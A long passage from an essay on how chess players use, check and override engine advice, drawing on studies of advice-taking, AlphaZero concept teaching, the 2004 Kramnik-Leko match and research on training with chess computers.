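Suppose Black has a king on h8, pawns on g7 and h7, and a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen that can reach g8. The engine's first choice is to move the queen to g8, where Black can take it. Few beginners would think of this. But the knight protects g8, so the king can't capture the queen and the rook has to. The rook now fills the king's only free square, and the knight moves to f7 with checkmate, provided no other black piece can interfere. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm this, and will then have their own reason to play the move.

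The check is easy because Black has only one legal reply. To confirm a forced win, a player needs one good move for their own side at each turn, but also an answer to everything the opponent can play. If the opponent has $r$ replies each time and the win takes $d$ moves, the number of lines to check is

$$r^{\,d-1}$$

If the opponent has only one reply to each move, there is a single line, however long the win takes. With three replies to each move, a six-move win has 243 lines, and with 30 replies it has more than 24 million.

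A tablebase move needs no checking, because the program that built the table has already covered every line. But the move comes without a reason. For the 1984 ending between Karpov and Kasparov, the table lists only the results of the drawing bishop move and its alternatives. A player who wants to know why another move loses can play it and follow the table's replies, but the table gives only results for those too. Playing the tablebase move anyway is sensible, though a player who does so fails the own-reason test.

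Quiet moves are the hardest to judge. Suppose that in a blocked position the engine scores a king move at +0.40 and a rook move at +0.30. The player plays out the main line, and twelve moves later neither side has won anything and the score is still +0.40. The case for the king move now depends on whether this final position is better than the one the rook move leads to, and the only evidence for that is the same engine's evaluation. A strong player may see something in the final position that explains the score, but anyone else can only run the engine for longer or try another one.

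According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), an engine's evaluation of a move often has little practical value for most players. The evaluation is based on the player following the move with a precise series of good moves, which is often beyond most players' ability.

Even when the engine is right, its move may not suit a player who has to continue alone, as in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated teams. If the player would find the winning follow-up only three times in ten and otherwise lose, the engine's move earns 0.3 points on average, while a move that leads to an even game earns 0.5. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an assistant that chooses moves by the score the player can expect from them. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict what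 people of a given rating would play and how they would then score. In simulated games, occasional help from this assistant generally improved results more than the same amount of help from Stockfish. In 600 games with 20 real players, it improved the results of weak and average players and did about as well as Stockfish's moves for strong ones.

A player who rejects the engine's best move because they couldn't handle the resulting position may be right. This reason applies less to a centaur, who will still have the engine's help on the next move.

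### How well do players use advice?

Experiments on chess advice suggest that players find it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate 20 positions. For each position, the players chose whether White or Black was ahead, and whether by 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own.

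Both advisers were human. One was an international master rated 2335, who got 75% of the positions right. The other was an unrated player who got 15% right, which is worse than guessing. Some participants knew which adviser they were hearing from in each round, and others knew only that the two were equally likely. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer when it differed from their first one.

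| Adviser | Weaker half of players | Stronger half of players |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be the master | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Known to be unrated | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Could be either | 27.3% | 15.3% |

Both groups took the advice less than half the time, even when they knew it came from a much better player. After seeing the master's answers, the stronger half got 50.8% of positions right, up from 41.8%, and the weaker half got 42.5%, up from 31.2%. Copying the master every time would have given them 75%. The unrated player's advice lowered the scores by three to five points.

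Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that participants could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know who was advising them. This result comes closest to the problem of the quiet move, because the participants saw only a number and had to decide whether to believe it. But they had just four minutes to reconsider ten positions, and people may trust a human adviser less than they would an engine.

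When players knew the advice came from the master, the stronger half adopted his answer only slightly more often than the weaker half, who more often moved part of the way towards it. This gives little support to Lancaster University's summary of the study, *Why don't we listen to experts?*, which suggests that the strongest players may have become strong partly by listening to advice. The weaker players did lose more by ignoring the master, mainly because they had more to gain.

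Hearing arguments for a move may help a player judge it. In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong tried "deception chess", in which a player takes advice from three people, only one of whom is honest. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player called Alex beat a computer opponent of roughly club strength. Alex believed every move he played had come from at least one adviser. He found judging their suggestions much easier than thinking of moves himself, and could tell that he was playing better than usual. However, he ended the game 70% sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

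Alex's best decision was also partly luck. On move 21 the honest adviser recommended an active queen move. One of the liars also thought it was the best move, but falsely claimed to worry that the queen would get trapped. Alex played a safer move, and an engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped.

The second game went worse. The player was a beginner, and his advisers were all rated about 1900 online. One of the liars suggested taking a rook, the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, and the beginner took the rook. White immediately captured his queen. A reply that direct should have been easy to spot, but he was running out of time. Two games can't establish much, but they fit the idea that checking a move is easier than finding one only when the player has the skill and time to check.

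*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, provides the best evidence on advice from a computer. In their experiment, about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official titles, played full games in which a program sometimes stepped in at critical moments. In some games it showed the best move, and in others it only warned that the decision was important. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. After seeing the best move, though, they made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them. After a warning, they improved less on the move itself but also played better afterwards.

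Expert players gained over 70% as much from warnings as from seeing the move, which suggests that they could find many of the good moves themselves once they knew there was something to look for. Poulidis and colleagues think that showing the move interrupted the players' own thinking. Narayanan and colleagues' work suggests that the best move often led to positions these players couldn't handle, which may be another reason seeing it didn't help more.

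### Would players notice a bad engine move?

None of these experiments gave players a bad move and told them it came from a strong engine, so they can't show how often people would accept one. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar test outside chess, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A chatbot gave some people correct answers and others confident wrong ones. People who consulted it followed over 90% of the correct advice and about 80% of the incorrect advice. Consulting it was optional, and people who were already sure of their answer may have been less likely to ask, so these rates probably overstate how readily everyone would have followed it.

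People are more willing to accept advice when they are unsure. In an experiment with visual pattern puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's prediction. People with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's in 81.8% of cases, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest confidence. Deferring less when confident is a good policy for people whose confidence reflects how often they are right, but probably not for a club player who feels sure that Stockfish has misjudged a position.

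Experts can do much better when they are able to recognize a correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who worked with AI systems in 24 matches. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, which is the kind of synergy meant when discussing centaurs. The players missed correct suggestions in only 3.9% of opportunities, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%. A quiz expert who can't recall a name may know it at once on hearing it, much as a chess player can see that a queen sacrifice works once someone points it out. Few players could recognize the better of two quiet moves that way. When the quiz players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless as a guide.

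Explanations don't reliably help people judge an AI's advice. In the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, and worked no better than displaying the AI's confidence. But Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this depends on how much effort the explanation takes to use. In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, and explanations reduced it in some conditions.

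An engine's main line is the closest thing it gives to an explanation. If Vasconcelos and Jörke are right, the line should help a player judge a forced tactic, where following it takes a few seconds. It should help much less with a quiet move, and might make the player more confident without good reason. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Ciancarini and Pareschi found only nine studies of explanation among the 84 bodies of chess research they reviewed. None of the 38 that involved human players focused on the quality of the players' own explanations, which one would need to know to apply the own-reason test.

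### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

If anyone can learn to judge quiet engine moves, the best players in the world should be able to. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero that don't appear in human chess. All four were current or former holders of world championship titles.

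The researchers first had to find such ideas. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then compared the line that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. For each possible idea they looked for a set of weights $v$, as many of them zero as possible, for which

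$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the list of numbers for a position in the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ the list for the matching position in a worse line. Weights that satisfy this pick out something that the chosen line has more of, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality picks out something that it avoids.

Fewer than 2% of the ideas passed both of the researchers' tests for use in teaching. In the first, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions of a given kind had to learn to find them in new positions after training on examples. This removed 97.6% of the ideas. The second test removed 27.1% of the rest, because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them consistently better than human games did.

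One surviving idea involved a bishop move that looked like a waste of time. The grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, as most players would. AlphaZero put it on g5, let Black attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Black's pawn now stood on h6, where it weakened the king's position. A few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on its original square.

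Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no description of the ideas, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The scores below count moves that matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
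| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

At the start, even world champions chose a different move from AlphaZero in three-quarters of these positions. Sometimes a player found AlphaZero's move but misjudged it. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes cases in which a player mentioned the move but didn't choose it.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which puts the gain about seven standard errors above zero and would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each idea counts as one observation, the variation in these changes implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. That is still fairly good evidence that the improvement wasn't pure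 luck.

What the grandmasters learned is less clear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and that seeing the solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested ideas could have separated these possibilities. The researchers made this comparison when training the network, which learned much less from random positions, but not with people.

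The scoring also can't distinguish understanding from imitation. A player who has noticed that AlphaZero often reroutes its queen can match its move without knowing why it is good. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the plans. One of them explained what a queen move prevented, what it protected and which pawn advance it prepared, which is the kind of reason a player needs to pass the own-reason test. No later test measured whether they retained the ideas or used them in games.

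The four players also had advantages that most engine users lack. They studied groups of related examples that the researchers had selected as teachable, whereas someone using an engine during a game sees one unexplained move at a time.

### When does overriding pay?

A player who can't fully check the engine's move still has to decide whether to play it. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a much weaker human partner an "asymmetric error channel", because the player has fewer and fewer engine errors to correct but can still reject a good move.

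How often an override must be right depends on what the player stands to gain and lose. If a correct override gains $g$ and a wrong one loses $l$, then overriding pays on average when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

Suppose a correct override gains 20 centipawns and a wrong one loses 15. For overrides to gain on average, the player must be right more than 15/35 of the time, or about 43%. At 40% they lose an average of one centipawn per override, and at 50% they gain 2.5.

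That gets harder to reach as engine errors become rarer. A player might notice 80% of the engine's mistakes and always find the better move, but also see a mistake in 10% of the positions where there isn't one. The table shows what would happen to this player over 1,000 positions with two engines.

| | Engine wrong in 10% of positions | Engine wrong in 2% of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 80 | 16 |
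| Wrong overrides | 90 | 98 |
| Share correct | 47% | 14% |
| Average effect per override | +1.5 centipawns | −10.1 centipawns |

The player is equally perceptive in both cases, but their overrides help the weaker engine and harm the stronger one. To avoid making the stronger engine's play worse, they would have to cut their false alarms from 10% to about 2%. These figures are invented, and they assume a remarkable player who notices 80% of Stockfish's mistakes. They show how people could have improved engines' play in 2005 and made it worse twenty years later without losing any skill.

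In practice a player would struggle to measure $g$ and $l$. By the engine's own evaluation, every override loses something, even a correct one, so the player needs other evidence, such as a much deeper search, a tablebase or the results of many games. Centipawns are also a poor guide to results when both moves lead to a draw.

The calculation looks better for the player where engines have a known weakness, because a correct override can gain a lot. Suppose the engine scores one line at +1.50 and another at +0.60, and the player suspects that the first leads to a fortress. Switching to the second line might gain 0.2 points on average if they are right, since they would still have to win from there, and lose 0.05 if they are wrong. They need to be right only 20% of the time to break even. Edwards's rook move against Cruzado Duenas was an override of this type.

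### What today's engines still get wrong

Fortresses are also unusual in that a person can sometimes check them more easily than an engine can, using one argument to cover every line that a search would have to go through one at a time. In the simplest example, White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a dark-squared bishop against a black king on a8. White is far ahead in material but can't win. The black king blocks the pawn from promoting on a8, and the bishop can't attack the king there because a8 is a light square. If White's pieces take away all the king's other squares, the result is stalemate, which is a draw.

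Modern engines don't need this argument here, because the position has few enough pieces for a tablebase to give the result. But the same sort of reasoning works in larger positions that no tablebase covers. The player lists the ways the stronger side could break through, then checks that the defender can stop each one and will always have a harmless move to play. Letting the engine play both sides for a while also helps. If its score stays at +1.50 for 30 moves and nothing on the board has improved, the advantage may not be real.

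It is unclear how often this knowledge is still useful. In 2004 Peter Leko refuted, at the board, a line that Kramnik had prepared with a computer. Stockfish has recently improved at judging fortresses. It may still misjudge some, but a player should no longer assume that a high score in a blocked position is wrong. The break-even rate of 20% may be easy to reach with an engine that misjudges many fortresses, but impossible with one that misjudges very few.

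Engines' weakness at long-term plans is more likely to remain. Even those with neural networks can't calculate a plan that takes dozens of quiet moves to show a benefit, so Edwards's engine gave him little help in choosing moves against Osipov.

In such a position, departing from the engine's first choice risks little. If another move loses one centipawn when the player's plan is mistaken and gains 20 when it is sound, the plan needs to work only about one time in 21 to break even. The player still needs the engine to rule out moves that lose by force, but even a fairly doubtful reason of their own is a better basis for choosing among the remaining moves than the order in which the engine lists them.

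## Whose moves does a grandmaster play after preparing with an engine?

A grandmaster may prepare with an engine for months, but during the game they have only what they remember and what they can calculate. With no engine to rule out losing moves, they should have more room for their own judgment than a centaur does. But their preparation may already have led them into a position they would never have entered without the engine.

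### From the engine to the board

Players preparing for a title match hire a team of "seconds", strong players who analyze openings for them. Kramnik and Leko had three grandmasters each in 2004, according to ChessBase's *It's a matter of seconds*. Javokhir Sindarov had several helpers, including another leading Uzbek player, Nodirbek Abdusattorov, for his match against the defending champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, which began near Geneva on 24 November 2026 (ChessBase, *The hour of the seconds*, 2026). In ChessBase's *A quick pre-match interview with Vladimir Kramnik* (2008), Kramnik said he had begun collecting a team in November 2007 for his match in October 2008.

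The seconds also need computers. ZME Science reports that Ian Nepomniachtchi prepared for a title match with computing power from Skoltech, a Russian research university. *How computers changed the world of chess* (Kelemen, 2025) describes top grandmasters renting machines in the cloud.

The team first works out which openings the opponent is likely to allow. It follows earlier games in a database until they stop being useful, then runs engines from there, hoping to find a novelty, a move nobody has played in a recorded serious game.

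The engine's first choice is often a poor novelty, because the opponent's team has probably looked at it too. Jon Speelman, a grandmaster who was a second to two of Kasparov's challengers, usually has his engine display three lines and assumes others do much the same. A sound move ranked fourth or lower can therefore be a better novelty, because a busy opponent may never have seen it.

Speelman (2024), in *The search for less than perfection*, illustrates this with Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu's game as White against Nepomniachtchi in the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. Speelman set up the position before White's 18th move and ran Stockfish for a minute.

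| Rank | White's 18th move | Score | Centipawns behind the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rook to e1 | +0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | queen to e2 | +0.02 | 9 |
| 3 | rook to c1 | 0.00 | 11 |
| 4 | pawn to a4 | 0.00 | 11 |
| 5 | bishop to f5 | −0.06 | 17 |
| 6 | rook to b3 | −0.07 | 18 |
| 7 | pawn to g3 | −0.14 | 25 |

Praggnanandhaa played the engine's sixth choice, 18.Rb3. Speelman thinks a person looking at the board would want to play this move, but someone reading only the engine's top three lines would miss it. If Black's queen retreats to a5, White pushes a pawn to d5, which is very unpleasant to face unprepared. Nepomniachtchi hadn't analyzed 18.Rb3 and spent 40 minutes on his reply.

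By the engine's scores, the rook move cost White 18 centipawns, which makes almost no difference between equal engines. The gain against a person can be much larger. Suppose the top move always leads to a draw, worth 0.50 points. Suppose the sixth move is worth 0.48 against an opponent who has prepared for it and 0.60 against one who hasn't. If $u$ is the chance that the opponent is unprepared, the sixth move is better when

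$$0.60u + 0.48(1-u) > 0.50$$

which means that $u$ has to be more than about 17%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a player might reasonably pass over five moves that the engine prefers.

This is an override, and the reason for it came from the player, because an engine's score doesn't account for what Nepomniachtchi's seconds had on their screens. The engine was still essential because it confirmed that 18.Rb3 was safe. Few players would risk an unusual move in such an important game without that check.

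Hikaru Nakamura took even less risk against Sergey Karjakin in 2015. His pawn move 15.e4 had appeared in a game six years earlier without success. Engines scored it at 0.00 because the main lines ended in perpetual check, a draw in which one side keeps checking the king. Nakamura had studied the complications, but Karjakin apparently hadn't, and his next move lost. A player choosing by score alone would have had no reason to prefer 15.e4 to any other drawing move.

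Younger grandmasters seem to do this deliberately. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes another 2024 Candidates game, which Praggnanandhaa won after answering the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, with a move that engines had long rated inferior. Leko, who was commentating, hadn't seen the move in 25 years.

### Remembering it all

The player then has to memorize the analysis, which is harder than collecting it. In *Wetware* (2022), The Spectator's chess columnist admits that his brain "goes to sleep" while Stockfish is running, and that he finds its answers hard to remember unless he has first asked a question of his own. If he is right, understanding a line also makes it easier to remember, so players who only copy moves from the screen are more likely to get lost later.

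Players never use most of what they learn. In 2004, Kramnik's seconds worked through the night on one opening, and the next day Leko often chose another. The amount players have to learn has probably grown since. Kelemen argues that grandmasters can no longer specialize in a few openings, because opponents can prepare too deeply against them. Kramnik complained in the Russian Chess Federation's *Vladimir Kramnik Interview, Part Two* (2016) that growing home preparation left players less fresh during games.

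Eventually the player reaches a position that they haven't studied or can't remember. Opponents have good reason to force this, even with a slightly bad move. Speelman (2025) warns that an unexpected move may be objectively losing and still leave the prepared player in trouble, if the position is wild and they have to refute the move alone. He says the player starts the game as a centaur and becomes a "mere rider". But the player still knows roughly how the engine scored the position and remembers ideas from related lines.

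Praggnanandhaa must have known that his position against Nepomniachtchi was good, but he had either not analyzed far enough or forgotten the details. The winning line was very difficult. He chose another line, and Nepomniachtchi saved the game.

Fabiano Caruana had a similar experience at the Grand Chess Tour final in August 2026. Speelman opens *Beware the Centaur's Hooves* (2026), a column on engine-assisted novelties, with Caruana's preparation at the event. In the semifinals, Caruana surprised Wesley So with a novelty in the Berlin Defence, an opening known for being very hard to beat. Liebig (2026), in *GCT Finals*, reports that Caruana soon had a winning position and continued with strong preparation for several moves. Then So pushed his f-pawn, a dubious move that left the prepared lines, and followed it with several more inaccuracies.

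So's mistakes made Caruana's position even better, but Caruana now had to work out each move himself and used a lot of time. Between moves 24 and 33 he lost his whole advantage, and the game was a draw. The preparation may still have had some effect, because when the two played an extra blitz game, So avoided the line, and Caruana won.

The engine-prepared moves gave Caruana a winning position, but he then let So escape with moves of his own. He may have understood the novelty very well and still failed to find nine or ten good moves in a difficult position with little time. His failure to win isn't fair evidence that he had merely approved the engine's choices up to that point, because a player can be able to explain a move without being able to win the position it leads to.

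### Kramnik against Leko

The eighth game of the 2004 world championship match shows much more clearly what happens when a player approves a move that turns out to be bad. Kramnik, the champion, and Leko were tied at 3.5 points after seven games. Kramnik had White and allowed the Marshall Gambit, a favorite of Leko's in which Black gives up a pawn to attack White's king.

In ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik* (2005), an interview reprinted from the magazine New in Chess, Kramnik says that some hours before the game, his team was studying a position that might arise after Black's 21st move. They looked at the knight move 22.Ne4, which seemed slightly better for White and carried little risk. Then they noticed that White could take a pawn instead with 22.axb5. That also seemed better for White, but they had very little time to check it.

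Kramnik reached that position on the board the same day. According to The New York Sun's *Homework*, he had been playing quickly, while Leko had to work out his own moves during the game and had spent 50 minutes on his 16th. Leko had between 15 and 19 minutes left. While Leko thought about his 21st move, Kramnik decided in the rest room to answer the expected queen move immediately with 22.axb5, so that Leko couldn't think while Kramnik's clock was running. The next four moves were as follows.

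| Move | Kramnik (White) | Leko (Black) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | pawn takes pawn on b5 | bishop to d3, attacking the queen |
| 23 | queen to f2 | rook to e2, attacking the queen again |
| 24 | queen takes rook | bishop takes queen |
| 25 | pawn takes pawn on a6 | queen to d3 |

White had a rook and three pawns for the queen, which is nearly equal by the usual piece values, and the pawn on a6 was two moves from becoming a queen. Kramnik's preparation ended there, and Leko's 25...Qd3 refuted it.

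White can promote the pawn and still lose. If the pawn advances to a7, Black gives a check, sacrifices the bishop on f3, gives another check and brings the knight to g4. White then promotes with check, Black's king moves out of check, and White can't prevent checkmate. Kramnik moved his king instead. Leko sacrificed the bishop anyway, then gave up a knight to win a rook, and Kramnik resigned after Black's 32nd move.

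In The New York Sun's promotion line, checkmate comes 23 plies after White takes on b5. A short search would stop well before that and count White's dangerous pawn as a large asset. According to ChessBase's note to the 2008 interview, Fritz at first evaluated 23.Qf2 as good for White and found the refutation after a few minutes. The commentator Mig Greengard, in an exchange printed in ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004), said that the promotion line confused Fritz for a while but everything was clear within minutes. The team therefore needed to let the program run a little longer, and The New York Sun's explanation that the position was too deep for a computer looks wrong.

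But a shallow search explains only part of what happened. In ChessBase's *What did Vladimir say?* (2004), a translated interview with the Russian newspaper Sport Express, Kramnik says he had already seen 25...Qd3 when he took the pawn on move 22, but thought it would lead to a draw by perpetual check. He also believed the position couldn't be losing because he assumed his team had checked it with the computer, but they hadn't. "We didn't have time to look, but I decided that we saw it," he said.

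So Kramnik was relying on an engine result that didn't exist. He had found the critical move himself and had a reason to worry about it, but he trusted that the engine had checked it. He played fast to put Leko under time pressure. That was sensible, but it would have applied to any move in his preparation, so it gave him no reason to prefer this one.

Kramnik also believed he could have found the refutation. He said that if Leko had had 40 minutes left, he himself would have taken his time, seen the problem and played something else. This is quite credible, even though losing players often think so, because Kramnik had seen the first move of the refutation and Leko found the rest with his clock running low. Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, also thought Kramnik might have found it if he had been working during the game.

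Kramnik had another chance after taking the pawn. Annotators in both reports recommend moving the queen to d1 on move 23, which leads to a draw by repetition in The New York Sun's analysis. Feist wondered whether Kramnik's team had found the right move and Kramnik had forgotten it, remembering only the attractive queen sacrifice and that the line was supposed to be fine. Kramnik's own account makes this unlikely, but a player who has memorized a conclusion without the reasons for it can easily make that mistake.

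Kramnik told Sport Express that he hadn't made a single move of his own in the game. This is slightly exaggerated, because he must have chosen the last seven moves himself, in a lost position, but it is accurate about the important part of the game. By the replacement test, another player who trusted the same notes would have made the same moves and lost, while a more suspicious one might have stopped on move 22 and played for a draw.

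Kramnik won the last game to tie the match 7–7 and keep his title. By 2008 Leko was one of his seconds, and Kramnik joked that ChessBase's engine had given him bad advice.

A modern engine would almost certainly expose the flaw in this line before anyone could memorize it, so preparation fails this way less often. Even with faster engines, a player can still wrongly assume that somebody has checked a position. That risk may have grown, because teams now store far more analysis than any player can go through.

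### Playing with less preparation

Players can avoid these problems by aiming for less from the opening. Speelman says that Carlsen often tries only to reach a playable position that he can fight from without having to remember much about it. This gives up the chance of winning through preparation, so it suits players who expect to outplay their opponents later.

But players prepare even for quiet openings. In the second game of the 2026 match, Gukesh chose the London System, in which White develops the pieces to much the same squares whatever Black does. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 2* (2026) reports that Sindarov was ready for it. Gukesh spent a lot of time on two decisions and then repeated moves for a draw.

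Chess960 goes further, because nobody can memorize much opening analysis for each of its 960 possible starting positions. FIDE already had a world championship in the variant, called Fischer Random, and in February 2026 it recognized the first one under the name Freestyle Chess. Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final at Weissenhaus, Germany. Behrend (2026), in *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*, says that Carlsen won the decisive third game from a dead lost position.

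The result is weak evidence about how much grandmasters' success depends on memorized openings. If most of it did, the best players in ordinary chess should lose much of their advantage in Chess960, yet the world number one won. But the other players near the top of the event were also elite grandmasters, so the result doesn't show whether an outsider with poor opening preparation would have done better under these rules. Kramnik guessed in 2008 that better preparation and stronger nerves together explain perhaps 5 or 10% of who wins a title match, but he was talking about opponents who were both very well prepared.

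Chess960 takes away the memorized moves, but a player can still use what they have learned from engines about how to play. A preference for active pieces, for example, works from any starting position.

### Engines and style

AlphaZero's games, which DeepMind began publishing in December 2017, gave players new preferences to copy. Commentators often pointed to its early advances of a rook's pawn, usually the h-pawn. A pawn on h6 denies a square to a king castled nearby, which may leave the king short of safe squares for the rest of the game. The advance takes several moves and brings no immediate gain.

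They also noticed that AlphaZero gave up pawns, and sometimes more, for activity that might last 30 moves. A program with handwritten rules would usually reject such a sacrifice unless it calculated a way to win the material back. Kelemen calls AlphaZero's style aggressive and dynamic, and says it exploited the kind of long-term advantages that people had once considered their last edge over machines.

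Neither idea was new in 2017. Frank Marshall introduced the Marshall Gambit, which gives up a pawn for lasting activity, against José Raúl Capablanca in 1918. A grandmaster's rook's-pawn advance in 2019 therefore can't be attributed to AlphaZero on its date alone. A fair measurement would compare how often players made the advance before and after AlphaZero within the same openings, because the move suits some openings better than others. It would also need to account for Stockfish, which improved a great deal in the same years.

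People had made similar claims about earlier engines. Morris (2016) writes in *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess* that observers linked Carlsen's willingness to play "ugly" but effective moves to computers, although Carlsen himself played down their role in his early training. Morris also reports that Murray Campbell, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, thinks deeper preparation may lead to more draws. Morris notes that the 2016 title match began with seven draws, but seven games between two very careful players don't tell us much about the cause.

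### Has play become more uniform?

Many players think engines make them more alike. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper about language models that imitate individual grandmasters, describes this as a widespread concern when discussing its survey about style. In the survey, 70% of respondents agreed that style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess completely. However, the survey measured opinions, and hearing the same engine evaluations during broadcasts may lead people to believe that players have become alike.

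*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares five centuries of human games with AlphaZero's training and shows that their first moves changed in opposite ways. In the earliest recorded games, White nearly always began with 1.e4, and the range of popular first moves then widened over time. In each of three training runs, AlphaZero began by giving all first moves equal weight, including bad ones, and gradually narrowed its choices. If people were simply converging on an engine's preferences, we would expect their choices to narrow eventually too.

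First moves are a crude measure, though. Players may choose among more openings than before and then follow the same engine line in each one until move 20. The range of openings also began to widen centuries before computers, so a study of engines' influence would have to test whether the widening has slowed down or sped up since engines arrived.

An earlier study, Levene and Bar-Ilan's *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* (2006), looked a little further into the game. It compared moves from 26 opening positions in two books, one compiled from human games and the other from games between engines, and found a strong association. Engines then commonly started games from prepared books that drew on human practice, so the similarity may show that the engines were following human play.

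Counting openings can also miss the kind of uniformity that people complain about. Suppose three players each play only one opening, and no two play the same one. Later, all three learn all three openings and play each in a third of their games. Every opening still accounts for a third of all games, so overall variety hasn't changed. Each player has become more varied, but their openings no longer distinguish them. If Kelemen is right that elite players now have to know everything, something like this may have happened to them. Testing this would require comparing players with one another, preferably including their choices later in the game.

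### Training against a computer

The evidence on whether computers made people stronger players is much better. *Training with AI*, by Gaessler and Piezunka, uses 1.6 million tournament games from 1970 to 2000, played by more than 50,000 players in Western Europe and the Soviet Union and its successor states. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but spread to Soviet players only after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

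They used a method called difference-in-differences. If $W$ is the average performance of Western players and $S$ that of Soviet players, the estimated effect of the computers after 1977 is

$$(W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

If, to use invented figures, Western players improved by 30 points while Soviet players improved by 10, the estimated effect of computers would be 20 points. This method removes the effect of anything that helped both groups equally, such as better books that everyone could read.

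Western players improved after 1977 compared with Soviet players, who partly caught up after 1989. The Soviet catch-up is less convincing on its own, because much else changed for Soviet players in those years. But Gaessler and Piezunka found other signs that the computers mattered. Early machines were more useful to practice against with White than with Black, and players improved more with White. Easier travel or better tournaments would probably have helped with both colors. Only players weaker than the machines of the time benefited, and those who lived where there were few chess events benefited more.

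The computers mostly helped people who had lacked good opponents, so the gap between stronger and weaker players narrowed. Speelman describes a similar change in opening preparation, where Bobby Fischer and Kasparov were each far ahead of their rivals, but all the top players now have excellent software.

However, players with access to computers were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the computers' steady level of play. A tired person may suddenly leave a piece undefended, but someone who practices against a computer sees fewer such mistakes and so gets less practice at punishing them.

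This finding may not apply fully to players today. The study covers people who used computers mainly as opponents, while grandmasters now use engines mostly for analysis. They can also play people online at any hour, which should give them plenty of blunders to practice on. Some are good at exploiting human weakness. In the last round of Norway Chess in 2025, Caruana couldn't find a win against Gukesh, who had only a few seconds left. Caruana pushed a pawn, though he thought this probably allowed a draw. The engine marked the move as a serious mistake, but it surprised Gukesh, and Caruana won. He said afterwards that it wouldn't have worked if Gukesh had had 30 seconds.

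An engine normally assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, and on that assumption it could not have recommended that move. Caruana's reason for playing it depended on the clock and on his opponent, and would have been a bad reason a minute earlier.

### Memorized moves and learned preferences

A player who follows an engine-prepared file from move 1 to move 20 can use it only in the positions it contains, while a player who has learned from engines to value active pieces can apply that preference much more widely, including in positions where it is wrong.

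Changing a position slightly helps to distinguish a player who has memorized a move from one who understands it. Suppose a player has memorized that White should push the h-pawn on move 12, but this time Black has opened the center first. If the player pushes the pawn anyway because it is the move they memorized, they have learned very little. A player who understands the advance will know that it takes time and may weaken their own king, and will consider whether Black can attack in the center before the pawn becomes dangerous. Whether or not they then push the pawn, they can give a reason that would have led them to reject the move in other circumstances, which is enough for the own-reason test.

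Players can also have preferences they can't defend. Someone who pushes the h-pawn in every game because AlphaZero did is applying a habit to new positions without understanding any better when it works. The puzzle scores of the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions couldn't show whether they had gained understanding or only such a habit. Chess960 would be a good way to test for the difference, because players have to decide for themselves whether an idea still makes sense with the pieces on unfamiliar squares.

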